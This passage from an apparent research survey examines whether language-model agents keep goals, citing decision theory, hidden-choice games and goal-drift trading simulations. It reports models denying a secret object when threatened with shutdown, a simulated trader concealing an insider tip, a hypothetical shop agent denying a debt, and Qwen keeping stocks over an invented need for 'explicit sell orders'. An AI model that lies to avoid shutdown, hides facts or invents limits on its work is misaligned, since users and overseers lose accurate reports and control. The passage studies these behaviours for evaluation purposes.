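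When the grid changed slowly, bold agents did better because they wasted no time rethinking. When it changed very fast, cautious agents did best, presumably because their plans would otherwise have gone out of date. All of these agents pursued points throughout. But a cautious agent in a fast-changing grid could set off towards one hole after another, and an observer reading the transcript might take this for a lack of any stable goal.

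Cariani objects that an agent should reconsider because something relevant has changed, not because time has passed. An earlier Tileworld study by Pollack and Ringuette used a rule closer to this, in which the agent reconsiders only if

points for the new hole − points for the current target > *v*

where *v* is a threshold that the designer chooses. With a threshold of 5, for instance, an agent on its way to a 10-point hole would ignore a 12-point hole but stop to think about a 20-point one. With a threshold of 1 it would think about both. The two agents would then behave differently in the same grid, although they want the same thing.

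Such a check has to take much less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. Cariani points out that the check therefore can't perfectly predict what deliberation would decide. Even a well-designed agent will sometimes miss a good reason to change course, or stop to think and then carry on as before. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an alternative looks good enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to check, such as price.

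Language-model agents can reconsider at every step, so they resemble the cautious agents unless their training or their notes hold them to a plan.

### The absent-minded driver

The good reasons for changing course discussed so far all involve the agent learning something. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an agent that does best by acting inconsistently even though it learns nothing new and its preferences never change.

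A driver in a bar is planning the trip home. The highway has two exits, which the driver can't tell apart. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. On reaching an exit, the driver won't remember whether they have already passed one, and can't use notes or other memory aids.

If the driver chooses one action for every exit, the best choice is to drive on and get 1. Getting home would require driving past the first exit and taking the second, and no fixed rule can do that when the exits look the same. Random choice can. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the chance of getting home is *p*(1 − *p*) and the chance of ending up at the motel is *p*², so the expected payoff is

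4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The expected payoff there is 4/3, compared with 1.25 for tossing a coin and 1 for always driving on.

A driver who follows this plan ends up in the disastrous area on 3/9 of trips, at home on 2/9 and at the motel on 4/9. The results vary from trip to trip even though the driver always wants the same thing. On every trip that ends at home, the driver passes one exit and then takes another that looks identical. So in-run and cross-run consistency are both low, and making the driver more consistent would lower the average payoff.

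The same can happen in the coffee shop. Suppose the supplier's bill comes up on Friday morning and again in the afternoon, and compaction has removed any record of whether the agent has dealt with it. The agent can't check its bank account, and paying twice is as bad as not paying. An agent that always pays will pay twice, and one that never pays will leave the bill unpaid. An agent that tosses a coin each time has a 50% chance of paying exactly once.

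But this defence of inconsistency covers few real slips. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that random choice can beat every fixed plan only when an agent can't tell whether it has already faced the same decision earlier in the same run. With other kinds of forgetting, some fixed plan does at least as well as random choice. Most AI agents can also write things down. A driver with a notepad could make a mark at the first exit and get home every time.

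### Should the driver change the plan on the road?

Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the plan on reaching an exit. In the simplest case, the driver has planned always to continue. At an exit, there is a 50% chance that it is the second one, so leaving the highway has an expected payoff of 2, whereas the plan gives 1. But the driver knew all along that there would be an exit, so arriving at one provides no new information.

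The random plan has the same problem. With *p* = 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so on arriving at an exit, the probability that it is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If the driver could now choose a new *p* for the rest of the trip, the expected payoff would be

0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*)

This is highest at *p* = 1/3, at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who made this change at every exit would average only 1 per trip, down from 4/3, even though the change looks like an improvement.

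Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. A driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and has to take the action at the other exit as given. If the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then leaving and continuing at this one both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so the driver gains nothing by abandoning the plan. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reaches the same plan by treating the driver as two separate agents, one for each exit.

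Not everyone agreed. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) survey the replies and mention an approach, described by Barton Lipman, in which the driver assumes that any change made now will also apply at later exits. The only plan such a driver would not want to change is to take each exit with probability 5/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein see no reason to rule out such a driver, and say they remain confused about how to resolve the paradox.

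The dispute is about what the driver should think on the road, and most of it doesn't matter to someone designing an agent. The designer chooses the rule before the trip starts, and no rule that treats both exits alike can average a payoff above 4/3. A language model given the same prompt at both exits will have the same probability of leaving at each, so it can't revise its plan at only one. That seems to favour sticking to the original plan.

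### Telling reconsideration from a slip

These theories weren't written about transcripts, but they suggest several things to look for in one. The first is whether the agent, when it changed course, had a reason that it lacked when it made the commitment. If the shop's fridge breaks on Friday morning and the agent spends the money meant for the supplier on a new one, it has a reason to delay payment that it didn't have on Monday. If it buys shelves from a catalogue it had already seen on Monday, nothing relevant has changed. The same test counts against the agent that broke its own one-task rule in the simulated startup, because it had already been instructed to run several tasks at once when it wrote the rule.

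The observer should look for the event that prompted the agent to drop the commitment, because an agent can always write a plausible explanation afterwards. A missing explanation is weaker evidence of a slip than a missing event, since on Bratman's account most reconsideration comes from habit. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, proposes a separate norm for plans that people abandon without reconsidering them.

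An agent that has really changed its mind should deal with the consequences. Cariani distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising the plans around it. Somebody who decides to skip a Broadway musical for a concert at home still has to cancel the hotel in New York. When the plan involves another party, the agent also has to tell them about the change. Levesque and colleagues give the example of one driver leading another home in a convoy. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way, he has to give up the goal, but he is still committed to letting the other driver know. Likewise, the shop agent that buys the fridge should tell the supplier that the money will be late and keep the $400 on its list of debts. If it says that the shop owes nothing, it has either lost track of the debt or is denying it on purpose, and the broken fridge doesn't explain either of those.

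The new plan should last until there is a reason to change it. If the agent promises to pay the following Friday, it should do so unless its circumstances change again. Frequent changes don't necessarily count against the agent, as long as each one follows a change in its circumstances. An agent in the absent-minded driver's position would fail this test and the others even while following the best plan available to it. An observer would need many runs to recognise such an agent, by checking whether it chose each action about as often as the best plan requires.

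An agent with a new goal could pass all these tests. It might see a catalogue for the first time on Friday, decide to furnish a beautiful shop, tell the supplier to expect a delay, cancel the milk order to save money and keep buying furniture for weeks. It would act in an orderly way, but it would no longer be trying to make a profit. So the observer also has to ask whether the new plan serves the old goal, as replacing the fridge does.

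An agent that drops a commitment because of a false belief can look just as orderly. If a summary wrongly lists the coffee bill as paid, the agent will drop the payment, treat the $400 as free to spend and never return to the bill. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, it has dropped the goal properly, because it believes the bill is paid. To find the error, the observer has to compare the summary with the bank statement.

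## Games in which a model must keep a secret choice

An observer can check an agent's actions against an earlier decision only if the decision was recorded, and a model can say that it has decided something without writing down what. Researchers study this case with guessing games, in which a player silently picks a word, number or object and then answers questions about it. The secret determines the correct answer to each question, so an observer who knows the secret can tell which answers are wrong.

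### Twenty Questions without an object

In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that a language model in the first role never picks an object and instead makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones. After the model has said that the object is man-made and fits in a shoebox, a teapot and a stapler are both still possible, and it hasn't settled on either.

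Shanahan and colleagues suggested a simple test using the game of twenty questions. Many chat programs let the user regenerate the latest reply. Suppose the user gives up and asks for the object, and the model says it was a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply several times, the model will sometimes say it was a stapler, which fits the earlier answers just as well. A player that had thought of a teapot at the start would say "teapot" every time. Shanahan and colleagues take a similar view of the characters that models play, which matters for changes of persona. They also point out that a model could easily fix the problem by recording its object in a private monologue.

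The secret, which some researchers call the model's "goal", is closer to a fact that the model has to keep track of to play the game. A model that has not chosen a secret object but tries to keep its answers consistent with each other may still be trying to play properly.

### Why a public transcript cannot hold a secret

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains why a model can't keep a silent choice until the next turn in the internal numbers it computes while writing a reply. The software that runs the model stores some of these numbers to save work, but the model's fixed weights and the text so far determine them completely, so they hold no record of a choice that never became text.

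Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this into an impossibility theorem about agents that see only the public transcript, meaning the conversation as the user sees it. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word, and the other player guesses letters. The theorem concerns two requirements on the host:

- All its replies must be correct for one fixed secret.
- Until the rules settle what the secret is, the transcript must leave at least one other secret possible.

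No agent that sees only the public transcript can guarantee both. To see why, suppose the host has announced a six-letter word and the player's first guess is A. The transcript allows both "planet" and "jungle". If the secret is "planet", the host must show an A in third place, and if it is "jungle", the host must say there is no A. But the agent's reply *y* depends only on the history *H* and the new guess *x*:

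*y* ~ π( · | *H*, *x*)

These are the same whichever word is the secret, so the agent's probability of replying "yes" is the same in both cases, as is its probability of replying "no". The rules require a certain "yes" in one case and a certain "no" in the other. One set of probabilities can't produce both, so choosing the reply at random doesn't help. The host could avoid the problem by revealing the word, but that would break the second requirement.

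The proof shows only that the agent must fail for *some* secret, which is less than the theorem's wording suggests. It doesn't rule out a host that plays "planet" in every game. Such a host needs no memory, because it can work out the same word again at each turn, and a player who doesn't know its habit would notice nothing. But an agent without private memory cannot keep a secret that could have been different in another game with the same transcript. The exception for fixed secrets has some practical relevance, because Baldelli and colleagues found that models strongly favour a few secrets, with one naming "planet" especially often and another "python".

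### Questioning copies of the same conversation

Baldelli and colleagues tested real models with a fork test, which copies a conversation at one point and asks each copy a different question. The test checks whether the answers fit one hidden choice. In the first game, a model hosted Hangman while a simple program guessed letters. After four turns, the experimenters asked one copy to reveal the word. They then tested five words that were compatible with the game so far, asking a separate copy about each. The model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four. In the second game, the model had to keep a medical condition in mind while the program asked about symptoms, as a trainee doctor might.

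The experimenters ran 50 games for each combination of agent, game and model, using two sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3. The plain agents saw only the public transcript. The retrieval agents also had one of four commercial or research memory systems, which store pieces of the conversation and look them up later. The other agents had some form of private memory.

| Agent | Hangman passes, range over four models | Diagnosis passes, range over four models |
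|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Retrieval memory (four systems) | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All earlier private reasoning kept | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, rewritten when the model chooses | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Retrieval systems mostly failed because they saved the wrong things. In one Hangman game, a system called Mem0 had stored the number of lives and that the user wanted to guess the letter H, but nothing about the secret word. A successful agent's notes included the word, "planet". Such notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, while keeping all the earlier reasoning took about ten times as much text.

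Forgetting doesn't explain all of the low diagnosis scores. The smaller Qwen3 model, which scored 18% even with notes after every turn, had a strong tendency to name the condition aloud, which the test counts as a failure. The other failures varied by model. The smaller GPT-OSS model usually denied every candidate, while the larger one often agreed to several words in the same Hangman position.

A short private note raised the larger GPT-OSS model's Hangman score from 12% to 98%. Since the model and the game were unchanged, this is good evidence for the lost-information reading. It isn't conclusive, because a model that merely follows whatever text is in its context would also follow the note.

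A model that seems to have lost its secret choice may never have made one. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman on three commercial chatbots. Gemini 3 chose a word and then lost it. Its reasoning summary first gave the word as "GALAXY", but when the user asked whether there was an A, the next summary gave it as "JUNGLE", and the model said no. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, showed no reasoning for this task, so it may never have chosen a word. Both chatbots told the user that they had one.

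Some products no longer discard private reasoning between turns. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI now lets developers carry a model's earlier reasoning into the next turn, and that newer Claude models keep theirs by default. A model can then retain a secret choice if it wrote that choice in its reasoning. An observer therefore needs to know how the product handles reasoning before drawing conclusions from a changed secret.

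Keeping the secret available to the model doesn't remove every slip either. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o up to 250 yes-or-no questions about a hidden object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 runs. Telling it the object at every step raised this only to 21%, and adding a correct ranking of all the objects by size, weight and other properties raised it to 27.5%.

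One contradiction in 250 questions fails the whole run, so even a low error rate produces a low pass rate. If the chance of a contradiction is the same at every question, a pass rate of 13.5% means about one contradiction per 125 questions, and 27.5% means about one per 190. GPT-4o was usually right, and telling it the object helped. But something else also caused errors, probably mistakes in comparing objects, which a note about the secret can't prevent.

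### Does the question find a choice or create one?

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model secretly chose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and a second model asked it yes-or-no questions. To check for a hidden choice, the experimenters copied the conversation after each answer, asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, and threw the copy away.

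In the number game, models changed their reported choice on anywhere from 17% of turns (Seed-1.6) to 100% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). When the secret was a named thing, the range was 11% to 38%. GPT-4o changed its reported number on 43% of turns, although another model, acting as judge, found no contradictions in its visible answers. Random sampling doesn't explain most of these changes, because the experimenters set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, which makes a model give its most probable reply.

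Luo and colleagues conclude that models' internal goals shift during a conversation. This assumes that the model had already made its choice before anyone asked about it, but the question may have prompted it to choose.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with two more recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and instructed the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to this point was identical in every game, so the model's state was too, and any secret choice would have had to be the same each time. But when Shkolnikov asked what the model had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten options. Repeating the question as the conversation went on produced changes like those in Luo and colleagues' study.

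In other games, the prompt told the model that its secret choice was option 8. The model then gave that option a probability of about 99.9%, and its answers almost never changed. In another test, Shkolnikov let the model state its choice openly and left that statement in the conversation. The model kept the same choice in about 99% of later copies.

This explains the drift fairly well. Each time Luo and colleagues asked, the model made a choice in a copy that they then discarded, so the next copy contained no earlier choice to stick to. Shkolnikov's comparison is limited because reading "option 8" off the prompt is much easier than remembering a silent decision. It does show that these models keep a choice once it is in the text, as did the private notes in Hangman.

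The reported choices still give some evidence of how the models pick. A model that picked at random from ten options each turn would change its answer about 90% of the time, but most models in Luo and colleagues' study changed theirs much less often. They probably favoured certain options, which changed as new questions and answers made others more likely. Claude's 100% change rate in the number game is higher than random picking would produce, so something about the question may have prompted a new answer each time.

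Training can also make the reported choice more stable without reducing contradictions. Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep the same probabilities over the ten numbers throughout the game. Its reported number then changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but the judge still found a contradiction in every game. A different training objective, which rewarded particular answers to the probe question, cut contradictions to 14% of games, although the reported number still changed on 32% of turns. So a stable answer to "what did you choose?" doesn't mean that the model's other answers depend on that choice.

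### Consistent answers without a secret

In Bulls and Cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and the player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. For example, if the secret is 12345 and the guess is 12385, four digits are in the right place. There are only 27,216 possible secrets, so a computer can check after each reply whether any number still fits all the replies so far.

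Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated several kinds of host. One ignored the history and gave each guess a score that would have been plausible on its own. It contradicted itself in 12% of games by the second turn, 79% by the fifth and all of them by the seventh. Another respected the history on 95% of turns and still contradicted itself in 12% of games. When the history was respected on 90% of turns, contradictions occurred in 24% of games.

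These errors build up because once no number fits the answers, no later answer can repair the game. A typical game lasts about six guesses, so the host that respects the history on 95% of turns ignores it at least once in about a quarter of games. In about half of those games no contradiction appears, mainly because a careless answer early in the game often still fits some possible number. Similarly, when an agent works on a long task, a small rate of slips per step produces a visible contradiction in many runs. A contradiction somewhere in a long transcript is therefore weak evidence that the agent had no goal.

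The simulation also included a host that never contradicts itself but has no secret number. At each turn, it picks a random number from those that fit its earlier answers and scores the guess against that number. The player needs 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host that chose a number at the start. The averages match because both hosts produce any given sequence of answers with the same probability, just as drawing a random remaining card each time gives the same odds as shuffling the pack beforehand.

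The answers in a game can't show that the host ever committed to a choice. Suppose the shop agent tells a supplier that it has settled on a maximum price for the next delivery. It refuses $450, then accepts $400. Those answers are consistent with a fixed maximum, but the agent may not have had one in mind when it said it did.

A host can benefit from this. Kocakir and Ugurdag's last host always gave whichever answer left the most numbers possible. It never contradicted itself, but the player needed 8.37 guesses on average, 41% more than with an honest host. So a host can behave strategically without making a slip. To rule this host out, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a program outside the model draw the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess, which the player can check against the number at the end.

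Real assistants are much less consistent than the host whose answers always fit its earlier ones. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game, it said that it had chosen a number and contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, it said that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that conflicted with at least four of its own answers. In the other game, it said that it had forgotten the number.

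The assistant's early answers narrowed down the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would, which suggests some attempt to play. But in one game it gave the same score five times in a row, as if it were repeating its last reply instead of scoring the guess. The first observation fits an agent trying to host a game without the memory it needs, and the second fits an agent with no stable goal. Five games are too few to say how common each pattern is.

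### Denying the object under threat

In all these experiments, the real models gained nothing by contradicting themselves. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) added an incentive to do so. The model secretly chose one of three to five objects, such as a bus, a motorcycle, a bicycle and a car. After some questions had left several objects possible, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked about a different one of those objects in each copy. If the model said no in every copy, it must have denied the object it had chosen in one of them.

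The experimenters compared three versions of the instructions. The first gave only the rules. The second added that the model would lose if the user got a yes when asking about a specific object. The third warned instead that the model would be shut down if it lost. Each model played 300 games under each version, covering every possible order of the objects in each list.

| Model | Denied every object, rules only | Denied every object, told what loses | Denied every object, threatened with shutdown |
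|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

Denying every guess isn't deceptive in itself. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues told models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked about each number in a separate conversation. If a model picks a number each time, its probabilities of saying yes to the ten numbers should add up to 1. Seven of the 17 models had a total of 0 because they never said yes, even though nobody had threatened them. They may have said no because any single guess is usually wrong.

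Forgetting is a poor explanation for the denials in Marioriyad and colleagues' game, and the strategic reading fits much better. The same models never denied every object when they were given only the rules, so they could evidently play correctly. The instructions also made them write down the selected object in every reply, and those replies stayed in the conversation history.

The deception rate counts only the yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't distinguish lying from switching objects. Suppose a model has been writing "car" in every reply. In the copy that asks about the car, it might write "car" again and answer no, which would be a lie. Or it might write "bus" and answer no, which would be true of the new object but would break the rule against changing it. The written objects would show which it did. Either would help the model avoid losing, but only the lie would conflict with what the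 model had just written.

Two details weaken the case for a survival strategy. As printed, the threat doesn't specify what counts as losing, so the model had to infer that it would lose if the user identified its object. The results also varied with the category of object and the order of the list, which would be unlikely to sway an agent with a firm policy of avoiding shutdown. At a temperature of 0, the games in each category differed only in the order of the list. Qwen denied every animal in 16 of 24 orders, but every vehicle in only 4 of 24.

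Another objection is that the model was only playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues point out that training data contain many stories about AI systems that fight to avoid being switched off, so a model that reads a shutdown threat may respond as the AI systems in those stories do. In their view, there is nobody behind the role who wants to survive. Their argument is mainly about models that have not yet been trained as assistants, and they say it is unclear how such training affects it. They also warn that a model playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person under a severe threat.

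Despite this objection, the behaviour is still goal-directed as long as assuming that Qwen wants to avoid shutdown helps to predict its denials. But the objection does affect how far the prediction should extend. A role that comes from one sentence in the prompt may disappear when that sentence is removed, whereas a goal built in by training should show up in other situations too.

One way to check would be to reverse the incentive by telling the model that it will be shut down if it denies its object. A model trying to survive should then admit to the car, while one playing a devious AI might keep denying it. Shkolnikov tried a similar reversal in which the model plays a stock trader who has traded on an inside tip and has to report on the trade. The instruction to maximise returns made Gemma 12 percentage points more likely to favour concealment when hiding the tip protected the profits.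 When hiding it forfeited the profits, the instruction should have reduced concealment, but it still added 3 points. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The payoff seems to have had some influence, but the role pushed the models towards concealment even when that worked against the trader's stated objective. Shkolnikov treats these results as exploratory because the models didn't reliably register the payoffs.

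### Telling a lie from a guess

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to identify deception in models whose prompts gave them no incentive to deceive. They gave 16 models lists of facts such as "Lucy can contact Brenda" and "Brenda can contact Brandon", and asked whether the first person in a chain could reach the last. The answer was yes if the chain was complete and no if one link was missing. The models then got a shorter question that depended on the same missing link.

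They calculated two scores. The intention score measures whether the errors lean in one direction:

intention = log( share correct on complete chains / share correct on broken chains )

A model that is right on 90% of complete chains and 30% of broken ones scores log 3, or about 1.1, because it tends to see connections that aren't there. A model that is right on 60% of both scores 0. The behaviour score is the share of cases in which the model gets the long question wrong but the short one right. Wu and colleagues also asked every question in reverse, to cancel out any general habit of saying yes or no. They interpret the combinations as follows:

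| | Errors lean one way | Errors don't lean |
|---|---|---|
| **Often wrong on the long question but right on the short one** | Deception | Guessing |
| **Rarely so** | Hallucination | Truthfulness |

In hidden-choice games, a host that makes up its answers and one that lies to avoid losing both contradict themselves, so counting contradictions can't distinguish them. The direction of their errors can help, because a host that makes up its answers should err in all directions, while one that lies should err in the direction that favors it.

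For most of the models, both scores rose as the chains got longer, and models that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of deception that the models initiated themselves. But a model could easily score high on both without deceiving anyone. It might assume that a long list of contacts probably connects up, but work through short lists properly. Its errors on long lists would then tend to be wrong "yes" answers, and it would often get the follow-up right.

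Shkolnikov adds that the follow-up shows what the model favours after an easier question, which may not be what it "believed" when it answered the harder one. The same doubt applies to asking a model for its secret number. The contact game also doesn't reward the model for misleading the user. The two scores can distinguish guessing from a systematic lean, but they can't show why the lean exists.

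To distinguish deception from making things up or holding a false belief, an experimenter has to change something that matters only to a deceiver. Shanahan and colleagues suggest varying what the other party knows. They imagine a dishonest car dealer with two buyers, one who knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to tell them different lies. A model that is making things up would give varied answers when the user regenerates its reply, and a model with a false belief would give both buyers the same wrong answer.

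Shkolnikov ran a version of this test with the stock trader. The trader's manager either already knew about the inside tip or didn't, and the payoff was the same in both cases. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. With negatively worded questions, these gaps shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

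An operator could run a similar test on the shop agent that denies its $400 debt. In one copy of the episode, the standing instructions would say that suppliers keep every email. In the other, they would say that the suppliers' old emails have been wiped. An agent that had lost track of the promise would be about equally likely to deny the debt in both copies. An agent that was lying to save money should deny it more often when the supplier has no proof.

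## Trials that tempt an agent away from its assigned goal

In the guessing games, an observer can't be sure that the model ever chose a secret. Researchers avoid this problem when they test for goal drift, a shift in an agent's behaviour away from its assigned goal during an episode. They write the goal into the agent's standing instructions, which the model receives at every step. To provoke drift, they add a second goal that conflicts with the first and record which one the agent's actions serve.

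### A fund manager with two goals

Several later studies build on the stock-trading simulation in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). A language model manages a fictional fund's portfolio with one assigned goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owns. In each simulated quarter, the agent receives a budget, prices and news, looks up figures, and then buys and sells stocks. The experimenters divided the stocks into those that serve profit and those that serve lower emissions, so buying stocks for one goal works against the other.

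In the pressure version, the agent also receives messages that favour the competing goal. Over 30 quarters it reads news about the fund's struggles, complaints from stakeholders and staff, and distracting technical questions. Once it starts to drift, it sees articles praising the new direction. It never receives a direct instruction to change its goal.

The goal-switching version has two phases. The instructions tell an agent whose main goal is low emissions to maximise profit first, until the fund manages $5 billion, and then to switch. The fund reaches that figure at a fixed time whatever the agent does, but the agent has to check the figure and notice. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the experimenters scored the ten quarters after it. The longest episodes ran to more than 100,000 tokens. A fourth version combined the switch with pressure messages. (The other version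 was a baseline with no pressure and no earlier holdings.)

Arike and colleagues measured drift with two scores. The action score is the share of available money that went into the right stocks in the baseline, minus the share that did under pressure. Shares of 80% and 60% give a score of 0.2. Unspent money counts as drift in this score, so an agent that stops trading can score badly even if it buys no wrong stocks. The inaction score applies after a switch, and measures how much more of the portfolio is still in the old kind of stock than in the baseline.

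### Results on the models of 2024

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all long superseded. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four drifted under pressure. Agents told to seek profit had action scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. Lack of ability is a poor explanation for these results, because the two stronger models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal under the plain instructions.

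In the goal-switching version, drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but its inaction score was 0.72 after the longest first phase with pressure messages added.

At the end of each run, the experimenters asked the agent what goal it was following. The answers broadly matched the scores. GPT-4o mini usually named the competing goal or a mixture of the two, while Sonnet always named the right goal, even in the condition where it kept most of its old stocks. An earlier version of the study, *Technical Report* (2025), advises against using this simulation to compare future models because it was already too easy for Sonnet.

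### Why steady drift doesn't prove a new goal

An agent with no stable goal should make errors in both directions. Suppose an agent makes ten purchases in a row for the competing goal. If it picked at random between the two groups, the probability of this would be about 0.001. If it had adopted the competing goal and acted on it 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.35. So steady drift in one direction is strong evidence that the agent changed goals rather than erred at random.

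But the probability would also be 0.35 if the agent had no new goal and copied its earlier purchases 90% of the time. The same pattern could appear if the instructions were unclear and the agent consistently misread them, or if it treated the emails as newer instructions. Experimenters have to change the transcript, the instructions and the emails separately to tell these explanations apart.

Arike and colleagues first replaced the transcript of the whole first phase with one repeated token, keeping the text the same length. Drift fell substantially for nearly every model, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. Next, they emptied the transcript at the switch but left the portfolio as it was. Drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase, which rules out a more complicated portfolio as the cause. This result doesn't distinguish copying from a changed goal, because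 emptying the transcript would also remove any text that had changed the agent's goal.

To better separate copying from adopting a new goal, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced everything the agent had said and done with a meaningless sentence. That sentence gives the agent no goal to adopt, so an agent that continues the pattern must be copying. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original trial tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

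Copying also causes problems when nobody has planted a competing goal. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small or older models in eight environments, including mazes and web shopping. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history and 68.9 when the program cut the history back to the latest round whenever it reached twelve rounds. Replacing the deleted rounds with a summary gave 68.8, so better notes don't explain the improvement. Deleting history should have lowered the scores if the agents had mainly lacked information.

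### Inherited drift in newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading trial with newer models, between December 2025 and February 2026. They measured drift from the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

If the agent has 70 of its 100 invested in line with the goal and 30 against it, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. When all the money is invested, the score is the share that works against the goal. Idle money counts half as much, so 70 in line with the goal and 30 in cash gives 0.15. An agent can get back to zero by selling the stocks that work against the goal, which was not possible under the cumulative action score in the older trial.

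In the main trial, agents had a profit goal and faced 30 quarters of pressure to cut emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift. Menon and colleagues tested Gemini and Claude with and without private reasoning before each reply, and the reasoning made no difference in this trial.

The experimenters then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them run the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning went along with the drift and usually increased it. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude typically named the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most models' results varied a lot between runs, even though the transcript came from the same GPT-4o mini run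 each time.

This is good evidence that the transcript can cause drift, since pressure alone had not made these models drift. But "copying" may not be the right word for what they did. The stocks on offer change during the simulation, so the new agent can't always repeat an earlier purchase. In one transcript, Qwen compared the emissions of six available stocks and recommended the one with the lowest, although its goal at that point was profit. It had picked up the rule behind the earlier purchases, which looks a lot like adopting a goal.

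### Naming the right goal but keeping the old stocks

*Inherited Goal Drift* also includes a goal-switching trial, in which the agent cuts emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then has to maximise profit. This tests whether a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats as the defining feature of goal drift.

Almost all the newer models recognised when to switch. Most then had low drift, but Qwen and both versions of Claude did not. When GPT-4o mini ran the 32-quarter first phase and the next ten quarters before another model took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. When the first phase lasted 16 quarters, Gemini with reasoning did too.

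The other models usually put each new budget into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission ones they already held. This failure can look like a mixed goal. Suppose an agent starts with $100 million in the wrong stocks and keeps them, but receives $10 million each quarter and invests all of it correctly. If prices don't change, its drift is 0.91 after one quarter and still 0.5 after ten.

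The instructions explicitly included old investments in the budget, so Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell them as drift. One of Qwen's transcripts suggests a different explanation. Three quarters after the switch, Qwen correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and called two old holdings "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", although its instructions didn't require any.

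*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose track of an intention. The intention may be missing from later contexts, or present but no longer connected to the things it concerns. Neither happened here, because Qwen named the goal and the stocks to sell in the same passage. If its stated reason is genuine, Qwen was wrong about what it was allowed to do, which fits the lost-information reading. Alternatively, the reason may have been an excuse for carrying on as before. The experimenters could test this by telling the agent that it needs no permission to sell, then seeing whether it sells.

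### Unclear instructions

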